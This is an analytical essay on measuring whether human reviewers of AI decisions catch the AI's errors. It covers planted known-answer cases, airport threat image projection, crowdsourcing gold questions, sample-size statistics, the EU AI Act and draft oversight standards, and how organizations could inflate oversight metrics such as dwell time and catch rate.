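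The supervisor also has to reread approvals, because the overrides can't reveal errors that the reviewer let through. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer approves everything, a random sample of 60 approvals will contain three missed errors on average and has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The good reviewer's 60 would contain about 0.6 on average. More than four times in ten, the good reviewer's sample will also contain a missed error, so one sample can't reliably distinguish the two reviewers, but repeated samples soon would. At six minutes a case, each sample takes the supervisor six hours. That is much longer than reading a number off a dashboard, which is probably why an employer would be tempted to score the number instead.

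## Are tests with known answers harder to fake?

Rereading approvals is slow because the supervisor has to work out the right answer to every case, and most approvals turn out to be fine. An employer can avoid much of that work by using known-answer tests, which are cases it already knows the answers to and mixes unannounced among the real ones. Only the reviewer's decision is scored, so leaving a test case open for three minutes doesn't improve the score.

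The ICO suggests mystery shopping in a part of its toolkit about keeping human reviewers from introducing errors into the system's later decisions. The loosely worded suggestion is to provide misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI", which would test whether reviewers keep a correct judgment under pressure. That is worth testing, because physicians in the heart-sound trial often gave up correct judgments. But an employer also needs to know what reviewers do when the AI is wrong and nobody has objected yet.

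*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes the catch rate on planted faults as an indicator of vigilance in that situation. Organizations would also periodically measure how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help. Comparing the two results would help show whether a reviewer who misses errors lacks the skill or has stopped looking. The paper gives reasons for its proposal but reports no experiment.

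### Planting an error

A claims office that uses AI to recommend payments could run the tests like this:

1. Staff collect mistakes that the AI has really made, using appeals, complaints and audits. Two experienced reviewers agree on the right answer to each.
2. Staff copy closed claims, change the names and dates, and attach an AI recommendation that contains one of these mistakes. They also prepare copies with a correct recommendation.
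3. The software adds both kinds to the ordinary queue at random times, in the same format as everything else.
4. The software records each reviewer's catch rate on the planted errors and false override rate on the correct copies.
5. The software withdraws each planted case once the reviewer has decided, before anyone pays or refuses money, and keeps it out of the office's ordinary statistics.

The correct copies expose reviewers who override everything. They also limit the damage if reviewers learn to recognize a test. If every planted case contained an error, anyone who spotted a copied claim would know to override it. With correct copies mixed in, the reviewer would know only that the case was scored, and would still have to find out whether the AI was right.

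Withdrawing a planted case is harder in some jobs than in others. Anthropic's test of permission prompts avoided the problem by changing only the displayed text. A hiring team that altered the AI's score for a real applicant would have to hold back the rejection and then review that person properly. Inventing an applicant avoids this, but a manager who looks the person up online will find nobody.

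These tests take little of the reviewers' time. If 3% of a reviewer's 200 monthly cases contain planted errors, the reviewer spends 36 minutes a month on those six cases, at six minutes each. Adding an equal number of correct copies would double that time. Preparing convincing cases is likely to take more work.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports have tested their security staff this way for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test image. If it was, the screener checks the X-ray again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their results.

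*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares screeners' results on planted threat images with their results on covert tests. The data cover 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item, which would raise the detection rate from 79% to about 85%.

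The screeners knew that the airport was monitoring their detection, and the score still predicted how they did on a separate, more realistic test. This is encouraging evidence that a known-answer score can keep some of its predictive value when people know about it. The airport had no unmonitored group, so we can't tell whether the score would have been more accurate if the screeners hadn't known. The result also comes from a single airport. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

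The score was better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Screeners detected a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% should not be expected to stop 90% of actual threats. The average score also rose over the four years, but the data could not separate improved skill from familiarity with the images. The airport used two collections of about 1,000 images each, which showed every item from four angles, and it replaced at least 10% of the images a year. A screener who saw the average of 345 planted images every six months would have seen many of the items several times.

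Some planted threats also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched images taken from an airport's own system. They found a threat more easily when it lay at an odd angle to the things around it, such as a tilted bomb in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all straight. About one image in six had this flaw. Removing it would probably have raised the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%, according to the researchers' model.

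The choice of bags mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out bags with little in them, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so including the emptier ones made the screeners look better than they were. An office that tests its AI reviewers could make the same mistake by planting errors in short files, where they are easy to find, even if the planted cases had no visible flaw.

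### Gold questions and the workers who spot them

Companies that pay people online to label text or images often mix in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. A common arrangement is to put one gold question on each page of ten tasks and drop workers who get less than 70% of the gold questions right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a paper on people who compare language models' answers, cites earlier work in which bonuses based on gold questions made workers more accurate.

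Good gold questions are expensive to write, so employers tend to reuse them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that in a small pool the questions repeat and workers flag them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) used records from a real job to simulate workers who pooled what they knew and answered only the questions that were probably gold. In some versions, these workers finished in a fifth of the usual time and still scored above 70%. They would have passed the quality check while ignoring eight questions out of ten.

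That simulation assumed that everybody took part and that nobody cared about the rest of the work. To see what people did in practice, Checco and colleagues then hired 244 workers from 46 countries to read product reviews and decide whether each mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers saw a mark on every gold question. They spent longer on the marked questions than workers without the marks did, but they did not neglect the others. They got 89% of the unmarked questions right, compared with 66% for workers who had no marks.

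The researchers suggest that knowing where the test was may have relieved stress. But the 66% looks like a fluke, because workers without any marks got about 90% of the same ordinary questions right in an earlier pilot. It is safer to conclude that the marks did no harm. The task was also short, and the workers knew that the people running it had supplied the marks. A claims reviewer who could recognize the tests among 200 cases every month would have more to gain from putting less effort into the rest.

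Another weakness is that these tests need questions with clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends choosing questions whose answers are highly certain. This is fair to the workers, who should not lose money over a matter of opinion, but it leaves out the cases on which experts disagree, and those may be the ones where an employer most wants human judgment. A reviewer could be very good at catching planted arithmetic mistakes and still not know how to handle conflicting medical reports.

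### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. If the same figures held for claims, an office that tested its reviewers on a batch in which half the claims were wrong would find that they caught 93% of the errors. In ordinary work, with one error per 100 claims, they would catch 70%.

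Planting errors all year partly solves this problem. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the office plants errors in another 3%, reviewers see an error about every 25 cases, whether or not a test is coming. Airports use planted threats partly for this purpose. An intensive test week once a year would give a flattering score and probably leave reviewers no more alert in the other 51 weeks.

Planting errors more often may also make reviewers more willing to override the AI in general, whether or not it is wrong. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who rarely see a target become less willing to say one is present, while their ability to tell the difference changes much less. In 1,000 real cases with 10 errors, raising the catch rate from 70% to 85% would stop one or two more errors. If false overrides also rose from 1% to 2%, reviewers would spoil about 10 more correct results.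 That could still be worthwhile if a missed error can kill someone and a false override only causes a delay, but the office has to measure both rates to know.

Instant feedback creates a different risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who rarely meet a threat outside the tests may assume a bag is safe once they learn the suspicious item was not planted. In the claims office above, three out of four errors would be planted, so reviewers who got an instant "not a test" message could easily start to doubt their own suspicion. The office could avoid this by letting every override stand until someone has looked at it, and reporting test results later.

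### Errors that nobody thought of planting

Staff can plant only mistakes they know about or can imagine. After an update, the AI may start to fail in a new way, for instance by confusing two patients with similar histories. A reviewer could then catch every planted mistake and still miss all the new ones.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* looks for this problem by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If reviewers miss 50% of the AI's own errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. The paper treats a ratio above one as a sign that reviewers share the AI's blind spots, which might happen if they read the AI's fluent explanation first and adopt its assumptions. The ratio would also be high if the planted errors were too easy to spot. In both cases, the score on planted errors makes the oversight look better than it is.

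The difficulty is finding enough of the AI's own errors. At an error rate of 1%, auditors would have to check about 2,000 cases to find 20 errors, which takes 200 hours at six minutes per case. An office might do this once a year for all its reviewers together, but is unlikely to do it for each reviewer. Airports have a similar problem with covert tests. Each test needs a person, a prohibited item and a trip through security, and the screeners in the four-year study averaged only two or three tests each.

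### Twenty planted cases are too few

Even perfectly realistic tests leave a lot to luck. If a reviewer's true catch rate is *p* and the office plants *n* errors, the measured rate will usually fall within about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the true one. "Usually" here means 95% of the time. The table uses a catch rate of 80% and assumes that each reviewer gets six planted errors a month.

| Planted errors | Margin either way | Gap needed to tell two reviewers apart | Time to collect |
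|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 25 points | 3 months |
| 50 | 11 points | 16 points | 8 months |
| 100 | 8 points | 11 points | 17 months |
| 400 | 4 points | 6 points | More than 5 years |

With 20 planted errors each, 50 equally good reviewers would typically score from about 60% to 95% or more. A manager who rewarded the top five and retrained the bottom five would be responding to chance. A pass mark wouldn't help much. If the mark is 70%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors fails about 9% of the time, and one who catches only 60% passes about 25% of the time. With 100 planted errors, the better reviewer would fail less than 1% of the time and the weaker one would pass about 2.5% of the time. But reaching 100 takes 17 months, and the AI and the reviewer may both have changed by then.

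Airports can plant far more test cases than most offices and still have too few to score each screener reliably. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Testing specialists recommend at least 0.8 when a result has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took 214 planted images per screener on average. In the last six months of the study it would have taken 324, because most screeners were scoring so high by then that their scores differed little. During that period, 82% of the screeners saw fewer images than that.

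*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb from earlier work that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of tasks a worker completes. For a reviewer with 2,400 cases a year, that is 49. The rule comes from research on combining many workers' answers, where misjudging one worker does little damage. With 49 cases, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, which is too wide for a decision about someone's job.

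Small samples are still good at exposing a reviewer who isn't reviewing at all. Someone who catches 80% of errors would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so missing five planted errors in a row is strong grounds for a conversation, if the errors were fair. An office can also pool its results. Twenty reviewers with 20 planted errors each produce 400 results, enough to show whether the office's oversight works in general, although the margin of error will be somewhat wider than four points because one person's results tend to resemble each other. For most individual reviewers, a few months of results can support feedback but not a ranking or a bonus.

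### Whether to announce what the test covers

The employer also has to decide how much to tell reviewers in advance. The economist Edward Lazear examined this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), using speed enforcement as an example. If there are many police or fines are high, keeping police locations secret makes people drive carefully everywhere. If there are few police and fines are low, drivers who don't know the locations will risk speeding everywhere, so announcing them at least slows traffic on those stretches.

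The same reasoning applies to a claim form with ten fields, any of which the AI may have filled in wrongly. Say that checking one field properly costs a reviewer an hour's effort a month, and that the office plants errors in two fields. If the reviewer doesn't know which two, each field has a one-in-five chance of being in the test. A reviewer who cares only about the score will check a field if

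chance of a test × penalty for failing > effort of checking

If the penalty feels as bad as three hours' work, the left side is 0.6 hours and the reviewer checks nothing. Announcing the two fields would make the reviewer check those two. If the penalty feels as bad as ten hours' work, the left side is two hours and the reviewer checks all ten fields. With an announcement, the reviewer would check only two.

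Secrecy therefore works best with frequent tests or heavy penalties. Heavy penalties are hard to justify when a score based on 20 planted cases has a margin of error of 18 points, so an office that wants secrecy should probably test more often. Reviewers who care about the claims will check some fields even without a penalty, so secrecy can work with lower stakes than the formula suggests.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied a milder form of secrecy in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for them, but the employer doesn't. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker can exploit that knowledge. If the weights stay uncertain until the work is done, the worker has a reason to spread effort more evenly, as insurance. A claims office could tell reviewers that it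 will score them on wrong amounts and missing medical evidence, then draw lots at the end of the quarter to decide which counts more.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that opaque incentive schemes can beat the best transparent ones, especially when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one of them. These schemes work because workers dislike risk, but they also expose workers to more of it. For example, a reviewer could do equally good work in two quarters and earn a bonus in only one.

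### What is fair to the reviewer

Planted cases deceive the people who review them, even if only for a few minutes. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) drew on two years of fieldwork at an Italian airport and found that threat image projection had unintended effects that could escalate workers' resistance. Checco and colleagues object that each gold question has exaggerated importance in a worker's record, because one answer can affect both pay and future work. Their objection is also statistically sound when samples are small.

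Most fairness requirements do not weaken the test. The office can tell reviewers that it plants cases, roughly how often, and what happens to people who miss them. It only has to keep secret which cases are planted. The screeners in the airport study knew about the monitoring and got immediate feedback, and their scores still predicted their results on the covert tests.

Reviewers should also be able to see the cases they missed and dispute the official answer. Disputes can improve the test too, since a reviewer who "failed" may have noticed something in the file that the testers overlooked. But reviewers will talk about cases they have seen, and if 20 reviewers each get 72 planted errors a year from a pool of 300, the office uses each error about five times. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. An office could explain each case in full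 after retiring it, which would delay the feedback by some months but let reviewers learn from a real mistake.

### Answerable for accuracy or for method

Scoring reviewers by their catch rate holds them accountable for being right. Older experiments on automation suggest that what people are held accountable for matters. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students follow a moving target with a joystick in a simulated flight while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most events, but the researchers had planted failures in it.

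In one version, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, the aid stayed silent on six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not.

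Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested accountability with this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who expected to be held accountable for their speed or their tracking of the target did not show the same benefit. So an employer that holds reviewers accountable for how many cases they finish should not expect them to become more careful about the AI's mistakes.

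The effect is less certain among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly similar scenarios in a simulator, and making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. It removed the extra errors that came with a less reliable aid.

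Employers can also ask people to explain how they made a decision. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful thought when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed its own view. A dwell-time target does not meet these conditions, because nobody asks the reviewer to explain anything.

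The audience's view matters because people try to please their audience. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that anticipating what a third party prefers can make decisions worse. In a recent example, the workers Almog studied relied less on the AI when they were watched, which made them less accurate.

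In the longest comparison of the two approaches, a ten-month forecasting tournament, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to be held accountable for their results, their methods, both or neither. People accountable for results made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for methods, and the gap grew over time. However, those accountable for methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Unlike forecasters, claims reviewers and hiring managers often don't find out whether they were right, but planted cases can give them some of that feedback.

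An office can ask reviewers to explain some of their decisions on planted cases, including the ones they got right. One reviewer may say that the diagnosis didn't match the treatment. Another may say that the claim number was in last year's format, which would show that the office needs planted cases that are harder to tell from real ones.

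## What changes when the scores decide a certificate?

A claims office that wants to know how well its reviewers work has a good reason to write harder planted cases if the current ones are too easy to recognize. But if an assessor will certify the office's human oversight only when its catch rate is high enough, harder cases would lower that rate, and the office could lose its certificate. The reviewers may never hear about this requirement, and their pay may not depend on it. The pressure falls on their managers, who choose the software, the cases and the people who take the test.

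### Who assesses whom under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on companies to assess their own high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a company that develops a high-risk system or markets it under its own name (the "provider") must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, take part in assessing some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment under other EU laws.

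None of these procedures certifies the employer whose staff use the system. Employers have their own duties, which VDE, a German engineering association, says include suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some lenders and insurers must also describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they write that description themselves. A hiring tool could therefore have a valid declaration because it comes with an override button and training material, even if the manager who uses it only glances at the candidates marked red.

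The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so standards bodies still have time to decide what should count as evidence of oversight.

### A standard still in draft

Much depends on harmonised standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as technical specifications that translate legal requirements and help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. If the oversight standard accepted dwell time as evidence, companies would have a strong reason to produce dwell time.

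The quality management standard has already reached that stage. It became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The human oversight standard is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the European draft, came out on August 7 and was open for public comment until October 7. DIN's contents list has sections on overloaded overseers, override functions and retrospective review, as well as separate sections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. A company can document awareness with a training certificate, but it could use a test to check whether people catch the AI's errors.

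Like the Act's conformity assessment, this standard is aimed mainly at the supplier. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, describes the main audience as organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

The European standards organizations are also in a hurry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional, temporary procedure for AI standards. If a draft passes its public enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders, but if the oversight draft goes through this procedure, the first edition could still contain a weakness that commenters noticed.

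International standards work offers companies less to certify against. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft for all types of organizations, provides guidance rather than requirements. The enquiry on the draft ran until February 16, 2026. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding *Human oversight guideline* for companies to use until the European standards are ready.

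### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways assessors could test oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while assessors record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

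A checklist is cheap but can miss poor oversight. Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring process with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. A checklist might well have counted the second overseer as an extra safeguard. Empirical tests come closer to the law's purpose, but they need specialists in user studies, and Langer and colleagues see no obvious answer to how often a company should repeat them. An update to the AI or a change of staff could make the last result obsolete.

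Behavioral metrics seem an attractive compromise because they come from real work, as an experiment's results do, but cost little more than a checklist. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company came up with afterwards. A log of long review times would make such a justification easier to write.

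### Better numbers from the same reviewers

A reviewer who wants to fake a better score has to do something on every case, even if only leaving a tab open, while an organization can raise everyone's score by changing one setting.

Suppose a manager decides 200 applications in five seconds each and spends a minute on each of another 200, for an average dwell time of 32.5 seconds. If the software locks the decision button for the first 30 seconds, the average rises to 45 seconds and no application looks rushed. The lock also adds 83 minutes of waiting, and the manager may recover that time by reading the other applications less carefully.

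A company can raise its evidence-opening rate to 100% by having the file open automatically beside the AI's recommendation. This might be sensible, since it puts the evidence where the reviewer will see it, but the log would then record the software's action rather than the reviewer's. An assessor comparing companies on this rate would rank this one above a competitor whose reviewers choose to open 80% of the files and read them.

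Override rates depend on what counts as an override. If reviewers reject five of 1,000 AI drafts and correct the wording of another 60, the rate is 0.5% counting only rejections and 6.5% counting both, and a company that wants to show independence can report the higher figure. It could also set a quota for overrides, which would push reviewers to change correct decisions, or delay fixing a known fault so that reviewers keep having errors to correct.

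The catch rate is vulnerable too if the organization runs the test. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors in simple cases and 40% in complicated ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, the organization scores 65%. If it moves most complicated cases into a specialist queue that the certificate doesn't cover, so that only 10% of the test errors are in complicated cases, it scores 85% even though no reviewer has improved. An assessor would find it hard to object, because there may also be good reasons for a specialist queue.

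Managers can also choose who meets the assessor. In an office of 20 reviewers who catch 60% of errors on average, the best four might catch 85%. If only those four take the test, the office scores 85%. The managers may not think of this as cheating, because it seems natural to send experienced people who can explain the system.

A company that assesses itself can also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. An office that catches 60% of errors on average has about a 10% chance of passing a test that requires it to catch at least 70% of 50 planted errors. If it runs ten separate tests, it has about a 63% chance of passing at least one.

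### Hospital records before and after an inspection

Hospitals have long experience with certificates of this kind through accreditation, in which an outside body inspects a hospital and confirms that it meets a set of standards. *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2014) covers four years at a 150-bed private hospital in Abu Dhabi, starting almost a year before an inspection in December 2009. Each month, physicians who did not know the purpose of the study audited a random sample of patient records, 12,000 in all. They scored 23 measures, most of which showed whether staff had completed and recorded a required step, such as a pain assessment or a consent form.

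Average compliance rose by 2.19 percentage points a month before the inspection, dropped by 3.95 points immediately afterward, and then settled about 20 points above its level before the preparations. The article describes the later trend as a loss of 2.16 points a month, but by its own definitions, that figure is the change in slope. Compliance therefore rose by 0.03 points a month after the inspection (2.19 − 2.16), which is practically flat. A real loss of 2.16 points a month would have added up to 78 points over three years.

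So the hospital kept most of its gains, although the accrediting body did not monitor it during those three years. Some steps slipped much more than the average. The completion rate for anesthesia and sedation consent forms fell by about 15 points after the inspection, as did compliance with the "time-out", a pause in which the surgical team confirms it has the right patient and procedure.

It is less clear whether patients benefited. Deaths, surgical infections and infections with a drug-resistant bacterium did not change significantly. But more than 99% of operations were already free of infection, which left little room for improvement, and one hospital has too few deaths to reveal a modest gain. The study can show that staff either kept better records or did more of the recorded steps, but it can't separate the two. Devkaran also worked in the quality department of the group that ran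 the hospital, which is a reason to want an outside check of the figures.

A second hospital did not show the same drop. Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues followed a 650-bed public hospital in Abu Dhabi through three inspections in eight years (*Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*). Average compliance was 89.2% before the first inspection and 95.2%, 96.3% and 97.4% in the periods after each one. Compliance did not fall significantly right after any of the inspections. This is evidence against the idea that certified organizations relax as soon as the assessors leave, though neither study had an unaccredited hospital for comparison.

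Of the 24 studies of patient outcomes in the literature review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, 15 reported benefits, five found none, and no study found overall harm. Better-run hospitals may be more likely to seek or keep accreditation, so the certificate may not have caused all of these benefits. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant gains and a possible rise in hospital deaths. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, which could explain the rise. But deaths from heart attacks also rose, and that explanation fits them less well because heart attack patients were severely ill to begin with.

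### Fewer deaths while inspectors were in the building

Stronger evidence on inspections comes from the United States, where the Joint Commission, a large accrediting body, inspects hospitals without announcing the date. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared older and disabled patients on Medicare who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Because the hospitals did not choose the week, the two groups should have been similar, and their recorded characteristics were.

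Among patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted difference was 0.38 points, or about one fewer death per 260 admissions, and its interval also nearly reached zero. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the actual drop in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes produced by chance.

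This is important evidence that people under observation do more than put on a show. Filling in more forms would not by itself help more patients survive, so something about their care probably improved. The improvement was temporary, so a certificate based on the inspection week would slightly overstate how safe the hospital normally is.

Improvements in the things inspectors look for don't seem to explain the lower mortality. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in a common hospital infection or in standard measures of patient safety. They suggest, as Miller describes in *Under Scrutiny*, that intense observation may have made clinicians more vigilant in general. Outcomes can therefore improve while the measures an assessor would be likely to check stay about the same. In the first Abu Dhabi hospital, by contrast, documentation improved greatly but outcomes didn't detectably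 change.

A visit from an assessor might make people who review an AI's work more alert in the same way, at least if they have the skill to recognize its errors.

### The falls that nursing homes left out

American nursing homes show what can happen when organizations supply the numbers for their own public rating. The federal agency that runs Medicare gives each home one to five stars for inspections, staffing and quality of care. The quality stars have relied largely on the homes' own reports, including how many residents suffered a major injury in a fall.

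Residents with serious injuries often go to a hospital, which bills Medicare. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, used those bills to check the reports of 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. They identified 98,669 hospital stays for falls that the homes should have reported. The homes had reported 60% of them, and 68% of the severe pressure ulcers that led to hospital stays.

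| Long-stay residents | Homes that reported under 50% of serious falls | Homes that reported 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of serious falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Published rate of falls with major injury | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Hospital stays for such falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Staffing stars | 2.98 | 3.21 |

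The two groups had almost the same rate of hospital stays for serious falls, but the homes that reported poorly looked much safer on the public website. They also had more quality stars, despite doing slightly worse on inspections and staffing. A home that had 100 serious falls and reported a third of them would appear to have had 33, while a home that had 40 and reported 94% would appear to have had about 38. A family choosing between them could easily pick the more dangerous one.

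The problem continued after those years. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls it checked.

HHS OIG notes that a lower score may discourage homes from reporting, but neither study can show how many falls homes left out on purpose. In the data that Sanghavi and Chen analyzed, homes in states with more reported falls tended to report fewer pressure ulcers. If dishonesty were the whole explanation, we would expect homes to hide both. Careless paperwork could also lower a home's published rate, and a home has less reason to look for mistakes that benefit it.

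The agency has since relied more on data that homes can't edit as easily. It added measures based on medical bills after 2016, and payroll records allowed it to revise the staffing rating in July 2022, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*. Inspections take place every 9 to 15 months, and critics cited in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* argue that homes can predict them well enough to fix problems beforehand.

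### When faking costs more than improving

An organization that needs a higher score can improve its reviews or only its numbers. Let *R* be the cost of real improvement, *F* the cost of faking it, *d* the chance that someone discovers the fake, and *P* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will improve its reviews if

*R* < *F* + *d* × *P*

Suppose hiring enough reviewers would cost €200,000 a year, while a timer on the decision button costs €2,000. With a 5% chance of discovery and a €1 million penalty, faking costs €52,000 on average, so the company buys the timer. At a 25% chance, faking costs €252,000 and hiring reviewers becomes cheaper. Many managers would want good reviews anyway, but a certificate also has to work for managers who would choose whichever option costs less.

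The formula suggests how a metric could remain reliable. Making it hard to forge raises *F* directly. Comparing it with outcomes raises *d*, as it did when researchers compared nursing homes' reports with hospital bills. In AI review, the outcomes would be errors found through appeals or independent rechecks.

Someone without a stake in the result should also collect the data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be independent of the team that builds or operates the AI, and proposes checking this with reporting lines and a conflict-of-interest register. Neither would reveal that an assessor needs to keep the company as a client.

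Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for that conflict in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of independent payment alone is unknown from this study.

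The last condition is that the organization can't predict exactly what the assessor will examine. Suppose temporary reviewers cost €1,000 a day. Bringing them in for an announced five-day audit costs €5,000. Keeping them for all 250 working days in case an assessor arrives costs €250,000, and the office then has more reviewers all year.

Making an inspection unannounced isn't enough, because people can change their behavior once the assessor arrives. An assessor of AI review can also recheck last week's decisions, whereas hospital inspectors can't go back and watch last week's care. If the assessor announces the audit only after choosing cases that reviewers have already finished, nobody can improve those decisions for the audit.

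| Metric | Cost to the organization of forging it | Check against outcomes | Collection without a stake | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Very low, with a timer | Weak unless someone also measures catch rate | Possible from raw logs, but they would include the forced waiting | High, since every second counts alike |
| Override rate | Low, with quotas or trivial edits | Possible if someone knows the right answers | Possible if an outsider defines an override | High if the company knows the target range |
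| Evidence-opening | Very low, with automatic panels | Weak, since the file may go unread | Possible, if logs separate people's clicks from the software's | High |
| Written reasons | Low, with a language model | Partial, since an auditor can check stated facts against the file | Possible if an outsider chooses the cases | Low if the auditor asks about random finished cases |
| Catch rate, with false overrides | High if an outsider plants the cases | Strong for planted errors, weaker for new kinds of error | Requires an outsider to write, plant and score the cases | Low if cases stay secret and change often |

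Dwell time and evidence-opening fail mainly because they are easy to forge. Having an outsider collect them doesn't help much, because the outsider would accurately record the effect of the timer or the automatic panel. At best, these two metrics can reveal weak oversight at a company that hasn't forged them.

Written reasons become more useful when the auditor follows them up in person. The auditor could choose a case from last week, show the reviewer the file again and ask which facts decided it. Few people remember one case out of hundreds, so the auditor should give the reviewer time to reread the file. A reviewer who let a language model write the original reason may still work out a good answer, but the auditor will at least learn whether the reviewer can judge such a case.

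Catch rate is the best measure, but only when outsiders control the test, draw the reviewers at random and cover the specialist queues. If an office wrote its own planted cases, picked its own reviewers and reported its best result, its catch rate would be almost as easy to forge as dwell time.

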